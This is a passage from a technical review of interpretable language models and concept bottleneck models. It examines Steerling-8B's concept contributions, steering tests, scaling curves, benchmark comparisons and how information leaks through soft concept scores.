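Guide Labs also scored the quality of all the concepts. Its coherence score, which combines three measurements of the concepts' vectors, was mostly 0.35–0.45 for known concepts and 0.20–0.30 for discovered ones, though the two groups overlap considerably when outliers are included. A language model also rated each concept from 0 to 10 based on its name and top tokens. Both groups mostly scored 7–8 for how clear-cut they were and 5–7 for usefulness. The company cautiously concludes that the discovered concepts are less coherent but may be similarly clear-cut and useful.

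The ratings are the weaker evidence, because a judge who sees both the top tokens and a name that summarises them will usually find that they match. Madsen and colleagues warn that a language model can approve a fluent name for a pattern that people would not recognise, which is why they tested the known names on people. They did not repeat that study for the discovered concepts. Their measure of name alignment, in which a language model compares a concept's name and description with its top tokens, also covers only known concepts, so its average of 3.77 out of 5 does not measure how well the other 101,196 concepts are named.

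### Would more concepts help?

To choose the design, Madsen and colleagues ran ablations on models with one to two billion parameters. In one ablation, they raised the number of discovered concepts from three to five times the number of known concepts. This did not measurably improve capability or interpretability, so they kept the smaller number.

Despite that result, the first 100,000 discovered concepts may not have captured everything. To save memory, each discovered concept's vector is a mixture of the same 256 directions, so the discovered part û can vary in only 256 of the 4,096 dimensions of h, however many concepts there are. Going from three to five times as many concepts adds more mixtures but no new directions. Whatever the concepts miss still reaches the output through the residual.

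In another ablation, each discovered concept had its own vector. Capability stayed the same, but concept contribution, which measures the concepts' share of the output scores, rose from about 0.80 to 0.90. Guide Labs kept the shared directions because separate vectors would have needed about 15 times as much memory.

None of the ablations removed the discovered concepts altogether, so it is unknown how much accuracy these concepts add compared with having only the known concepts and a residual.

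Removing the residual made the small model perform worse. On HellaSwag, a benchmark that tests whether a model can pick the most plausible of four endings to a short description, its accuracy was about 0.36 with the residual and about 0.31 without it. Guessing gives 0.25, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance. Its loss on new text was also clearly worse throughout training.

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that removing the residual from the finished 8B model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is compatible with the apparently opposite result above because a model can need the residual to learn but hardly use it afterwards. Early in training, the concepts are poor. Without a residual, the output layer receives only these concepts, and the task loss can improve the rest of the network only through them. With a residual, the network can learn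 to predict text first and rely more on the concepts later. In Steerling-8B's main run, concept contribution fell to about 0.62 and then rose to 0.85.

The finished model was also larger, and it was trained on far more text and with parts of its residual missing. The type of test may matter too, because a model can still choose the right one of four answers even if its predictions of individual words have become worse. Guide Labs tested the finished model on multiple-choice benchmarks, whereas the ablation also measured the loss on ordinary text.

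### The cost in accuracy

On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%, compared with 48–67% for six other models of similar size. Madsen and colleagues stress that the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. But one benchmark, GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, strongly affects the ranking. The last column below gives the average over the other six benchmarks.

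| Model | All seven | GSM8K | Other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 44.4% | 52.9% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2% | 13.1% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 17.4% | 54.6% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0% | 48.7% | 61.9% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% | 46.4% | 62.8% |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 70.3% | 60.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 67.5% | 67.3% |

Steerling-8B beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek overall, but it ranks last when GSM8K is excluded. Its GSM8K score was only 14.0% after the main training run and rose to 44.4% after another 150 billion tokens of training, which included extra mathematics and code. LLaDA, which also writes by filling in blanks, scores about ten points higher than Steerling-8B overall. The version of Steerling-8B that Guide Labs trained to follow instructions averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.4% for the corresponding LLaMA3 model.

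None of these gaps isolates the concepts' effect on performance, because the models also differ in training data, amount of training and design. The paper has no ordinary 8B model trained on the same text. The closest comparison is a set of much smaller models that Guide Labs trained both with and without the concept module. Some predicted the next token, as most language models do, and others filled in blanks.

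For each of four computing budgets, Madsen and colleagues trained models of several sizes and estimated the lowest loss that the budget could achieve. They then fitted a curve of the form

lowest loss = a · C^α

where C is the amount of computation. For models that predict the next token, α was −0.060 without concepts and −0.070 with them. This means that ten times as much computation reduces the loss by about 13% without concepts and 15% with them. For models that fill in blanks, α was −0.053 and −0.072, or about 11% and 15%.

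In these curves, the models with concepts improve faster than the ordinary ones, probably because the smallest concept models start with a large handicap that shrinks as they grow. The paper explains that the concept list has the same length at every size, so it takes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with ten million parameters but only 4% at eight billion. The curves therefore don't necessarily mean that models with concepts would eventually overtake ordinary ones. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* had earlier described the disadvantage of adding concepts as a small "fixed tax". The results suggest that this disadvantage doesn't grow with scale, but they can't show how large it is at eight billion parameters.

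A more detailed curve, fitted to the small concept models, predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. The prediction was close, but it compares concept models only with one another. In any case, it would not be surprising if using concepts hurt performance only slightly, since the residual passes on whatever the concepts leave out. The CBMs in earlier sections that predict from concept scores alone are much more constrained.

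Guide Labs reports in *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) that larger models separate concepts more cleanly and that more training data brings the concepts closer to human labels. But when the company trained Steerling-8B to follow instructions, the known and discovered parts overlapped more, and the independence loss rose from 1.55 to 2.86.

### What the 84–88% figure measures

Guide Labs often cites concept contribution as evidence that the model relies on its concepts. It reported more than 84% when it released the model and 87.6% for the same base model in the later paper. For each predicted token, the formula is

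concept contribution = (|known| + |discovered|) / (|known| + |discovered| + |residual|)

where each term is that part's contribution to the token's output score. In the earlier example, with contributions of 2.2, 3.2 and −0.4, it gives 5.4/5.8, or 93%.

However, the formula ignores signs. Suppose the known part contributes +5, the discovered part −5 and the residual +1. Concept contribution is then 10/11, or 91%, even though the known and discovered parts cancel and the net score of 1 equals the residual's contribution.

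Training could easily produce such cancellation. In a passage about a rental dispute, the labels add the same known part at every position, and it may promote "lease" each time. At most positions "lease" is the wrong word, so the reconstruction loss trains the discovered part to cancel that promotion. The independence loss only partly counteracts this, because it subtracts each part's average before measuring covariance. It therefore doesn't penalise a constant push in one part and an equal and opposite push in the other. The published averages don't show how much cancellation there is.

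A high figure could also come from contributions that don't affect which token the model chooses. Adding 5 to the score of every token leaves their probabilities unchanged, but if the 5 comes from the concepts, it raises concept contribution. Since the formula adds the known and discovered parts together, the 88% could come mostly from either. Reporting the two parts separately, with their signs, and comparing the chosen token with the next most likely one would be more informative.

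### Do the concepts drive the output?

*simulus shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Steerling-8B might look interpretable even if its concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The post describes the concept module as essentially an SAE placed before the output layer, with a loss that aligns its scores with labels. It argues that training a model to look good under inspection makes the inspection less trustworthy. For example, Steerling-8B detects known concepts in new text with an AUC of 96.2%, but it was trained to do that, so the AUC doesn't show that the model uses those scores to choose its words.

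The linear decomposition resolves part of this objection, because it shows that editing a concept does affect the output. If someone raises the score of concept i by δ and keeps the residual fixed, the output score of token y changes by exactly δ · Kᵢ·W_y, where Kᵢ is the concept's vector. The residual must stay fixed because, if the module recomputed it after the edit, the new residual would cancel the change.

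But the same is true of any vector. If we write h as r + (h − r) for a random vector r, the contribution of r to each output score is also exact, and changing r while keeping the rest fixed changes the output by a predictable amount. Nobody would say that r explains the model's decision, so an exact split is no evidence that the model relies on the concepts or that their names describe what they do.

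Removing the residual has little effect, which is better evidence because it suggests that the known and discovered parts together provide most of what the benchmarks require. This result doesn't show which of the two parts matters, or whether there is leakage.

One ablation supports the objection. Training for the small models began by giving the output layer a known part computed from the correct labels. Name alignment rose to about 3.7 out of 5 when training kept doing this half the time, but stayed near 2.6 when training gradually phased it out. The models were equally capable either way. As with the learned vectors in Hybrid CBM, good predictions did not require concepts that matched their names.

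Steering is a more direct test. It adds a concept's vector to the hidden states in several layers while the model writes. Madsen and colleagues tested 72 randomly chosen concepts and had a language model rate the text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept and how well it read.

| Method | Concept | Text quality |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
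| Steering, after the main training run | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering, final base model | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering expressed the concepts more strongly than a prompt did, but the prompt produced better text. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts never became active in the concept module, however strongly the researchers steered. Guide Labs therefore added short phases that trained the model to respond to steering. In a comparison of two shorter runs, these phases raised the concept rating only from 1.21 to 1.24 but improved text quality from 0.99 to 1.14. Much of the stronger response to steering therefore came from ordinary further training.

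*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reports a larger test with 100 concepts and 20 prompts per concept. Steering raised the concept rating from 0.015 to 0.783, while text quality fell from 1.633 to 1.371.

These results rule out the strongest version of the objection, that the concept vectors have no effect on the text, but they don't show that the concepts explain what the model writes without steering. Adding a vector that promotes "lease" and "tenant" will tend to produce text about renting, whether or not the model normally uses the concept's score. Testing whether it does would require lowering the scores of active concepts in ordinary text and checking whether the output changes as their names suggest. Nguyen demonstrates this suppression on a prompt about a withheld deposit, but the ratings measure only the effect of adding concepts.

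A safety test has a similar limitation. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that controlling a model's concepts reduced the share of harmful prompts that produced harmful answers from 80% to 29%. That was better than training a different model, LLaMA-8B, on 10,000 corrective examples. But one of the two techniques copies the whole pattern of concept scores from a refusal, "I cannot help with that", and applies it to the new answer. This could work even if none of the concepts matched its name. The comparison covers only harmful prompts, so it doesn't measure how often the method would refuse harmless ones.

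The steering ratings required a name and a description for each concept, so they presumably covered known concepts. The extra training phases also used text tagged with known concepts. Madsen and colleagues say that steering also works with discovered concepts, but report no separate results for those. Nobody has published a test of whether steering with the British English concept makes Steerling-8B write "colour".

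## How much accuracy do discovered concepts add?

Steerling-8B has no ordinary counterpart trained on the same text, but classifiers for images and short texts take far less compute to train, and researchers have run many direct comparisons on them. When the encoder stays the same, discovered concepts usually raise average accuracy by 0.3 to 6 percentage points, depending largely on how good the fixed concept list was. That is often enough to match a linear probe on everyday photographs, but black-box models are still more accurate on skin lesions. Better training can raise accuracy by a similar amount without any new concepts.

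### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison of concept bottleneck models should use the same encoder for all of them, because a better encoder can add more accuracy than better concepts. VLG-CBM, a 2024 model whose concepts come from a language model, identified 66.0% of the CUB birds when Gong and colleagues tested it with a small CLIP encoder, and 75.4% when Schrodi and colleagues tested it with an encoder already trained on those birds.

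Comparisons also have to use the same amount of training data. Like LaBo, Hybrid CBM was well ahead of the linear probe with one image per class, averaging 58.6% accuracy against 52.3% over eleven datasets, but Liu and colleagues found that Hybrid CBM and the linear probe both averaged 86.8% with all the training images.

Accuracy also depends on the number of concepts. When Liu and colleagues gave their model 20 GPT-3.5 phrases per class instead of five, its accuracy rose from 83.2% to 84.9% without any concept discovery. So a new method with a longer list of concepts would tend to score higher even if its concepts were no better.

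A comparison needs reference scores from three models: a fixed-list CBM, a linear probe and a stronger black box, such as a network fine-tuned on the task or a small neural network on top of the encoder. The stronger black box shows the accuracy people could get if they did not need concepts.

Many papers compare CBMs only with a linear probe, which can be much less accurate than the best black box. On Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes, a linear probe on a ResNet-50 encoder reached 47.3% in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026). The black box in Schrodi and colleagues' tests was a ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same family, but it was trained on Places365 itself and reached 53.7%. A CBM could therefore match the probe and still be about six points less accurate than an ordinary network.

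A weak black box makes a CBM look better than it is. Stammer and colleagues tested AnyBottle on PubMed-20k, where the task is to label the role of each sentence in a medical abstract. One black box, a language model with no training on the task, scored about 28%, little better than guessing. AnyBottle scored 43.8%, 16 points higher. When the black box was a trained network, AnyBottle only matched it, at 76.0%.

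### The share of the gap closed

One way to combine the reference scores is to ask how far discovered concepts move a CBM from the fixed-list score towards the black-box score:

share of the gap closed = (discovered − fixed) / (black box − fixed)

Liu and colleagues ran an experiment that suits this formula. They kept the number of concepts at five per class and replaced more and more of the GPT-3.5 phrases with learned vectors. The encoder and the data also stayed the same. Averaged over ten datasets, accuracy was 83.21% with only phrases, 85.45% with 40% learned vectors, and 86.78% with only learned vectors. The linear probe reached 87.09%. Replacing all the phrases therefore closed

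(86.78 − 83.21) / (87.09 − 83.21) = 3.57 / 3.88 = 92%

of the gap, and replacing 40% of them closed 58%. Replacing the phrases also helped more than adding to them, since going from five to 20 phrases per class had gained only 1.7 points. But the most accurate version contains no written concepts at all, so it depends entirely on the translator for readable names.

The share depends heavily on both reference scores, and much of the apparent benefit of discovery can come from repairing a poor list. When Liu and colleagues picked the five phrases at random instead of selecting them carefully, the fixed-list score was only 80.95%, and replacing a fifth of the phrases raised it by 3.1 points. Replacing a fifth of the carefully selected phrases raised the score by 1.3 points.

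The choice of black-box score also affects how much of the accuracy gap a model appears to close. Liu and colleagues and Gong and colleagues used the same eleven datasets and the same type of CLIP encoder, and both list LaBo's average as 85.72%. But the black-box linear probe averaged 86.84% in Liu and colleagues' tests and 87.38% in Gong and colleagues'. Hybrid CBM's average of 86.83% closes 99% of the gap between LaBo and the first probe score, but 67% of the gap between LaBo and the second.

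The share of the accuracy gap that discovered concepts close is meaningless when the gap is tiny. On ImageNet, for example, Gong and colleagues list LaBo at 83.97% and the linear probe at 83.90%, so there is no gap to close.

A share above 100% also needs careful interpretation. With 20 learned vectors per class, Hybrid CBM averaged 87.24% accuracy, slightly above the linear probe's 87.09%. Hybrid CBM computes each concept score as a dot product with the encoder's vector and combines the scores with a linear layer, which makes the whole model a linear classifier of that vector. A linear probe could represent the same classifier, so the small lead must come from differences in training, not from extra information in the concepts.

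### What the papers report

OpenCBM, which rewrites a classifier as a sum of phrases, has the largest apparent success. Tan et al. (2024) reported that it beat an ordinary network by 3.4 points on CUB. The table below lists that result alongside others. Only figures in the same row, which come from one paper, are comparable, because the encoders and datasets differ between rows. ResNet-50 is a smaller version of CLIP's image encoder, and ViT-L/14 is a larger one. Results from before 2025 are historical.

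| Method | Dataset | Encoder | Concepts | Fixed list | Discovered | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Res-CBM (2024, historical), listed by Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | CLIP ResNet-50 | 387 | 65.2% (LaBo) | 67.9% | 70.1% (linear probe) |
| OpenCBM (2024, historical) | CUB | ResNet-18, retrained | No limit | 74.3% (label-free CBM) | 83.3% | 79.9% (ordinary ResNet-18) |
| Discover-then-Name (2024, historical), listed by Gong and colleagues | CUB | CLIP ResNet-50 | 8,192 | 62.4% (label-free CBM) | 68.4% | 72.1% (linear probe) |
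| Hybrid CBM (2025), all concepts learned | Average of ten | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 5 per class | 83.2% (GPT-3.5 phrases) | 86.8% | 87.1% (linear probe) |
| Schrodi and colleagues (2025) | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 3,000 | 78.1% (label-free CBM) | 79.3% | 80.9% (original network) |
| PCBM-ReD (2026) | Average of eleven | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Little gain above 300 | 85.7% (LaBo) | 87.0% | 87.4% (linear probe) |
| Caption phrases in VLG-CBM (2026) | CUB | Same for both lists | 5 per class | 75.8% (language model's list) | 76.3% | None |
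| AnyBottle (2026) | AG News (text) | Gemma | 94 | None | 90.4% | 90.5% (two-layer network) |

Little of OpenCBM's 9-point lead over the label-free CBM comes from new concepts. Tan et al. retrained the encoder to move its vectors towards CLIP's average vector for each class, a training signal the ordinary ResNet-18 did not have. When they rebuilt the classifier from a random fifth of LaBo's phrases, it still reached 82.9%. The retrained encoder with a fixed concept list therefore accounts for all but 0.4 points of the lead.

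It is also unclear whether Res-CBM improved on a good fixed concept list. It scores 2.7 points higher than LaBo in the table, but Cagliyan and colleagues list LaBo at 68.1% on the same dataset, slightly above Res-CBM's 67.9%. Gong and colleagues list Res-CBM with the larger CLIP encoder at three points below LaBo on CIFAR-100 and 2.3 points below on average. LaBo can use up to 50 phrases per class, so its list may also have been more than ten times as long as Res-CBM's.

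Discover-then-Name is clearly more accurate than the label-free CBM, but on average it scores below CDM, a stronger model that uses a fixed list of concepts. Gong and colleagues included CDM, which dates from 2023 and learns which concepts on the list to use for each image. Averaged over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB, the label-free CBM scored 71.3%, Discover-then-Name 74.5% and CDM 75.5%. CDM's advantage came from CUB, the bird dataset, where it scored 72.3%. On CIFAR-10, Discover-then-Name was about a point better than CDM.

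Schrodi and colleagues compared their model with a black box that was harder to match, the network from which they took the encoder. Their discovered concepts closed 44% of the accuracy gap between the label-free CBM and that network on ImageNet, 25% on CUB and 18% on Places365. Accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points over three training runs, but all three used the same discovered concepts, so this figure excludes variation from the discovery step.

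The cleanest test of a concept list is by Cagliyan and colleagues, who replaced VLG-CBM's list with caption phrases and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.5 points, much less than in most other rows, where more than the list changed.

Their full caption model, CaBM, has no matching black box, such as a classifier trained on the image features of the model that writes the captions. It scored 73.9% on ImageNet and 76.9% on CUB. It did well on food, at 93.7%, but badly on flowers, scoring 84.2% where most of the fixed-list CBMs they include scored above 96%. Cagliyan and colleagues warn against ranking these models by accuracy because their encoders differ. Liu and colleagues made a closer comparison by replacing Hybrid CBM's learned vectors with image captions. The captions captured much less of what the classifier needed, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 68.4% to 60.7%, well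 below LaBo's 65.2%.

### Everyday, fine-grained and medical images

Averages over many datasets hide large differences between types of image. Gong and colleagues tested PCBM-ReD on eleven datasets with the same encoder, and these six show the range:

| Images | LaBo | PCBM-ReD | Linear probe | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-100) | 86.0% | 87.3% | 87.5% | 85% |
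| Textures | 77.3% | 81.4% | 81.7% | 95% |
| Bird species (CUB) | 81.9% | 84.8% | 84.5% | 110% |
| Aircraft models | 61.4% | 63.0% | 64.0% | 59% |
| Satellite images | 91.2% | 93.3% | 95.0% | 56% |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 81.4% | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0% |

On CUB, PCBM-ReD correctly classified about 15 more of the roughly 5,800 test photographs than the probe did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its three-point lead over LaBo is more convincing. Discovery helped more with birds than with aircraft, perhaps because birds differ in ways that a multimodal model can describe, such as beak colour.

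Discovery did not improve accuracy on skin lesions. Gong and colleagues suggest that general-purpose models struggle to describe tumours in the specific terms specialists use. If so, the encoder may detect useful patterns that are lost when a model describes them in words. Res-CBM, which chooses concepts from a general vocabulary, did much worse on these images, with 75.7% accuracy.

AnyBottle avoids this problem by keeping the SAE's directions and naming them afterwards. On ISIC-7, which is based on HAM10000, it came within 2.2 points of its black box, but it used 447 concepts. It was 0.3 points above the black box on the ten easy classes of Imagenette, 1.1 points above on flowers, and 1.8 points below on dog breeds. Its black box has two layers, so it is a harder standard than a linear probe. These figures are balanced accuracies, which weight every class equally. That matters for lesions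 because a model could miss most cases of the rare types without losing much ordinary accuracy.

M-CBM's concepts come from a network already trained on the medical task. MIT reports that M-CBM was more accurate than the other CBMs on both skin lesions and birds, but less accurate than the black-box models. Concepts from a specialised network therefore seem to help with specialised images, but nobody has yet matched black-box accuracy on these images with a list of concepts short enough to check easily.

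### Accuracy with a fixed number of concepts

A linear classifier can add up thousands of weak signals, so a long list of concepts may predict well even if each one is nearly irrelevant. De Santis and colleagues point out that the many small contributions can then outweigh the few large ones that a user sees in an explanation. They say that CBMs with concepts chosen in advance are often significantly less accurate than black-box models once researchers control for such leakage.

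The researchers who built VLG-CBM proposed comparing models at the same number of effective concepts (NEC):

NEC = nonzero weights in the final layer / number of classes

For example, if three bird species have 3, 5 and 7 nonzero weights, the NEC is 15 / 3 = 5. A stronger penalty on the weights lowers the NEC. Researchers then report accuracy at an NEC of 5, or the average accuracy across several NEC limits between 5 and 30.

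VLG-CBM needs few concepts per class. In Cagliyan and colleagues' tests, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 65.7% at an NEC of 5 and averaged 66.5% over limits from 5 to 30. Their caption phrases gave slightly higher accuracy than the original list on both measures, so the gain did not depend on using more concepts.

Other rankings are less certain. Gong and colleagues list VLG-CBM at 66.48% on CIFAR-100, behind Discover-then-Name's 67.50%. That figure equals VLG-CBM's average over limits from 5 to 30 in Cagliyan and colleagues' table, and the CIFAR-10 figures also match. Gong and colleagues therefore seem to have compared a model under a strict limit with others that had none. Discover-then-Name's one-point lead might disappear if both models had the same limit.

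In Schrodi and colleagues' results on Places365, limiting the number of active concepts changed which model was more accurate. Their model scored 52.4% with all its concepts active, compared with 51.7% for VLG-CBM, but only 51.2% when they allowed about 9% of the concepts to be active for each image. The limit did not change the order on ImageNet, where their model was ahead, or on CUB, where it was behind.

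But the two models were limited in different ways. An NEC of 5 limits the number of concepts for each class, but different classes can use different concepts. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so a model can have 5,000 nonzero weights, involving thousands of concepts. Schrodi and colleagues counted every concept that affected the score of any class for a given image. VLG-CBM used an average of 3,019 concepts per ImageNet photograph despite its NEC of 5, while their own model used 42. Across various settings, their model had the best trade-offs between accuracy and this count on ImageNet and Places365. VLG-CBM was more accurate only on CUB, where it used many more concepts.

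A limit per class keeps the list for each species short, which suits someone who wants to know what defines a species. The count per image is more relevant to someone who wants to know why the model chose one species over 199 others. M-CBM's NCC is a compromise, since it counts only the main contributors to a class's score for an image.

For text, AnyBottle shows that the concept list can sometimes be much shorter without losing accuracy. On AG News, its 94 concepts gave 90.4% accuracy, the same as a linear classifier with 31,477 concepts from the same dictionary. On PubMed-20k, accuracy was 76.0% with 100 concepts and 73.6% with 25,893.

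These results depended on a good black box to guide the selection. When the untrained language model guided it, AnyBottle scored only 70.5% on AG News, while a linear classifier on the same dictionary reached 88.3%. AnyBottle matched the black box's accuracy, but that accuracy was poor, so comparing only those two would have hidden a loss of almost 18 points.

### More accuracy from the same list

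If a CBM is less accurate than a linear probe, its concept list may be missing concepts, or its classifier may use the listed concepts poorly. Tapli and colleagues tested the second explanation with CBM-Suite, which keeps the concept list the same and changes the training.

They took the lists that GPT-3 had written for the label-free CBM and trained a concept layer to reproduce the scores from SAIL, a vision-language model. This layer was a small nonlinear network. They then trained the final linear classifier in two ways. The ordinary version learned from the correct answers, with a penalty on large weights. The other version also learned from a linear probe on the same encoder, a technique called distillation:

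loss = α · (classification loss + weight penalty) + β · (difference from the probe's predictions)

The correct answer identifies a picture only as a wolf. The probe's prediction might also show that it looks somewhat like a husky and hardly at all like a cat. Suppose the probe's scores for wolf, husky and cat are 4, 2 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%. CBM-Suite first divides the scores by a temperature, which was 2 for the two datasets below. The probabilities become about 67%, 24% and 9%, so the similarities between classes have more influence on training.

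ImageNet100 is a subset of ImageNet with a hundred classes. The results were:

| Dataset | Ordinary CBM | With distillation | Linear probe | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | 82.27% | 85.47% | 91.30% | 35% |
| Places365 | 33.64% | 35.44% | 47.33% | 13% |

The formula for these shares uses the distilled model instead of the model with discovered concepts. The figures are averages over ten runs. Distillation changed only the weights of the final layer, so both versions had the same concepts and the same scores. A missing concept therefore can't explain why the model was 3.2 points less accurate on ImageNet100 before distillation. Hybrid CBM gained about as much, 3.6 points, by replacing its whole list of concepts with learned vectors.

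However, distillation may have made the model harder to interpret. Matching the probe's predictions can conflict with keeping the weights small, so the distilled classifier may use more concepts per class. Tapli and colleagues also say researchers still need to check distilled models for leakage.

The source of the concept scores mattered even more. On ImageNet100, with the same ResNet encoder, CBM-Suite reached 85.6% accuracy when trained to reproduce SAIL's concept scores and 90.1% when trained to reproduce those of SigLIP, another vision-language model. The linear probe reached 91.3%, so switching to SigLIP closed 79% of the remaining gap, again without adding a concept. A stronger encoder raised the best CBM accuracy to 96.1%, though the probe also rose to 96.6%.

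Similar changes may explain part of the gains from discovery. PCBM-ReD introduced both new concepts and a new way to score them, which rebuilds the image's vector from phrases. When Gong and colleagues went back to ordinary CLIP similarity scores, accuracy fell significantly. Accuracy also fell when they kept the rest of their method but replaced the discovered phrases with ones a language model had written without seeing the data. The discovered phrases therefore helped, but they can account for only part of PCBM-ReD's lead over LaBo.

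An unnamed residual channel can also recover accuracy without adding any concept that people can inspect. Liu and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-100, a post-hoc CBM with a fixed concept list scored 56.0%. Adding the residual raised this to 69.9%, which is higher than Hybrid CBM's 68.4% and almost equal to the linear probe's 70.1%.

After distillation, 65% of the gap remained on ImageNet100 and 87% on Places365. Missing concepts and inaccurate scores may each account for some of that. To separate these causes, researchers could train a fixed-list CBM and a CBM with discovered concepts using the same encoder, the same teacher and the same number of effective concepts, and score both lists the same way. None of the comparisons above controls for all of these factors.

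## Does the accuracy come from the concepts?

A concept bottleneck model can become more accurate without learning a new concept, because a soft score can carry information that the concept's name doesn't cover. In the earlier example of four equally common bird species, A and B both have red wings and no hooked bill, so no classifier can get more than 75% of the birds right from the true concepts. Suppose the model scores "red wing" at 0.95 for species A, 0.70 for B, and 0.05 for C and D. Anyone who checks this concept will find it correct, since only the red-winged species score above 0.5. But a classifier that draws a line between 0.70 and 0.95 can tell A from B, so accuracy rises to 100% even though the model still has no concept for the striped crown that distinguishes the two species.

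Correcting a concept score can also make such a model's answer wrong. If someone confirms that a bird of species B has a red wing and raises the red-wing score from 0.70 to 1, the model's answer changes from B to A.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrated this kind of leakage with generated data in which the concepts contained no information about the answer. A CBM with soft scores was still highly accurate, but with hard scores accuracy fell to about 50%, as expected with uninformative concepts.

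### Measuring leakage

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* measures leakage with the concepts-task leakage score (CTL). It uses mutual information, written I, which is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a concept with true value c and predicted score ĉ, and an answer y, the formula is

CTL = [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y)

where H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer at the start. Negative results count as zero, since they indicate a badly learned concept rather than leakage. A model's CTL is the average over its concepts.

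With four equally likely species, H(y) is 2 bits. Knowing whether a bird really has a red wing halves the number of possible species, which gives 1 bit of information. The predicted score gives 2 bits for species A and B, because it identifies them exactly, and 1 bit for the other half of the birds, because it narrows them to two species. The average is 1.5 bits, so CTL for "red wing" is (1.5 − 1) / 2 = 0.25. If the hooked-bill score doesn't leak, CTL for the whole model is 0.125. A second score, interconcept leakage, similarly measures how much more information two predicted concepts give about each other than the true ones do.

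*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses another measure, starting with the concepts least related to the answer and gradually adding the others. At each step, it trains one classifier on the true concept labels and another on the predicted concept scores. If the classifier trained on predicted scores is more accurate, those scores leak information.

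Small differences in such measures may be unreliable, because researchers estimate the information from a limited number of examples. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) tested a related measure, mainly on synthetic data, and found that its stability depended on the type of classifier used to estimate it.

### What makes a model leak

High concept accuracy doesn't rule out leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* compared two CBMs trained on generated pictures of 3D shapes. Both predicted every concept and answer correctly. When the researchers replaced the predicted concept scores with the true values, one model did as well as a classifier trained on the true concepts, while the other fell 67 percentage points short. The only difference was that the second model was trained with a tenth of the first model's weight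 on the concept loss.

Across eight datasets, the correlation between this shortfall and CTL ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 and was always statistically significant. CTL therefore helps predict how a model will respond to corrections. But a model without a shortfall can still leak. The leaking bird model, for example, gets 75% right when given the true concepts, which is the best that a classifier trained on those concepts could do.

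The paper identifies four main causes of leakage:

- Too little weight on the concept loss. More weight reduces leakage, but in soft CBMs it never fell to zero.
- Scores that can express more than the concept. For yes-or-no concepts, unbounded scores leaked more than scores between 0 and 1. Concept embedding models, which use a whole vector per concept, can encode even more. On CUB, their accuracy stayed essentially the same after researchers removed up to 90% of the concepts.
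- An incomplete concept list. Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.
- A final layer that is too simple. When the answer depended on the concepts in a nonlinear way, a linear final layer led to more leakage in seven of nine comparisons.

Fixing the last cause could make the model harder to interpret, because designers choose a linear final layer so that people can read its weights. The third cause is especially relevant to concept discovery. People look for new concepts when a list is incomplete, which is also when the fixed-list model they want to improve is most likely to leak.

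### When accuracy exceeds what the concepts allow

In *CBM-Bench*, the effect was large on PartImageNet, a dataset whose concepts are coarse object parts. Hard CBMs did no better than a classifier given the true concept labels, but soft CBMs were about 60 points more accurate. The extra accuracy must have come from information other than whether each part was present. Some of this information may be harmless, such as how large or visible a part is, but a user who reads "tail: 0.8" cannot tell what else the number contains.

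The leakage scores fit this explanation. Alshami and colleagues found almost no leakage in hard CBMs and more in soft ones, especially on PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, which both have coarse labels for object parts. On CUB, where the concept list covers the task much better, hard CBMs reached 72–73% accuracy and soft ones 70–74%, so leakage can't have added much there.

Leakage could explain the gains in the previous section, which were usually between 0.3 and 6 points and mostly came from models with soft scores. If leakage can add 60 points on one dataset, a gain of a few points is weak evidence that a discovered concept supplied information the concept list lacked. The new method may only have more scores, or more flexible ones, through which information can leak.

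Leakage can also hide the value of a new concept. The leaking bird model's list lacks the concept "striped crown", but adding it would not raise accuracy, because the red-wing score already separates A from B. Repeating such comparisons with hard scores would make the results much easier to interpret.

### Why random words can work as concepts

Many CBMs that take their concepts from a language model have another weakness, which Tapli and colleagues call the linearity problem. In the label-free CBM, for example, a linear layer W_c turns the encoder's vector z into concept scores, and a second linear layer W_f turns the scores into an answer. Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one:

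W_f (W_c z) = (W_f W_c) z = W z

The last expression has the same form as a linear probe. With enough concepts, the CBM can copy any linear probe exactly, whatever the concepts are called. Suppose z has two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and a probe scores a class as 3z₁ + z₂. Two concepts named after random strings have the scores

s₁ = z₁ + z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − z₂

The final layer can then compute 2s₁ + s₂, which equals 3z₁ + z₂. If s₁ were the only concept, the layer could produce only multiples of z₁ + z₂, so the bottleneck would restrict the model. In general, this restriction disappears once there are as many independent concept vectors as numbers in z.

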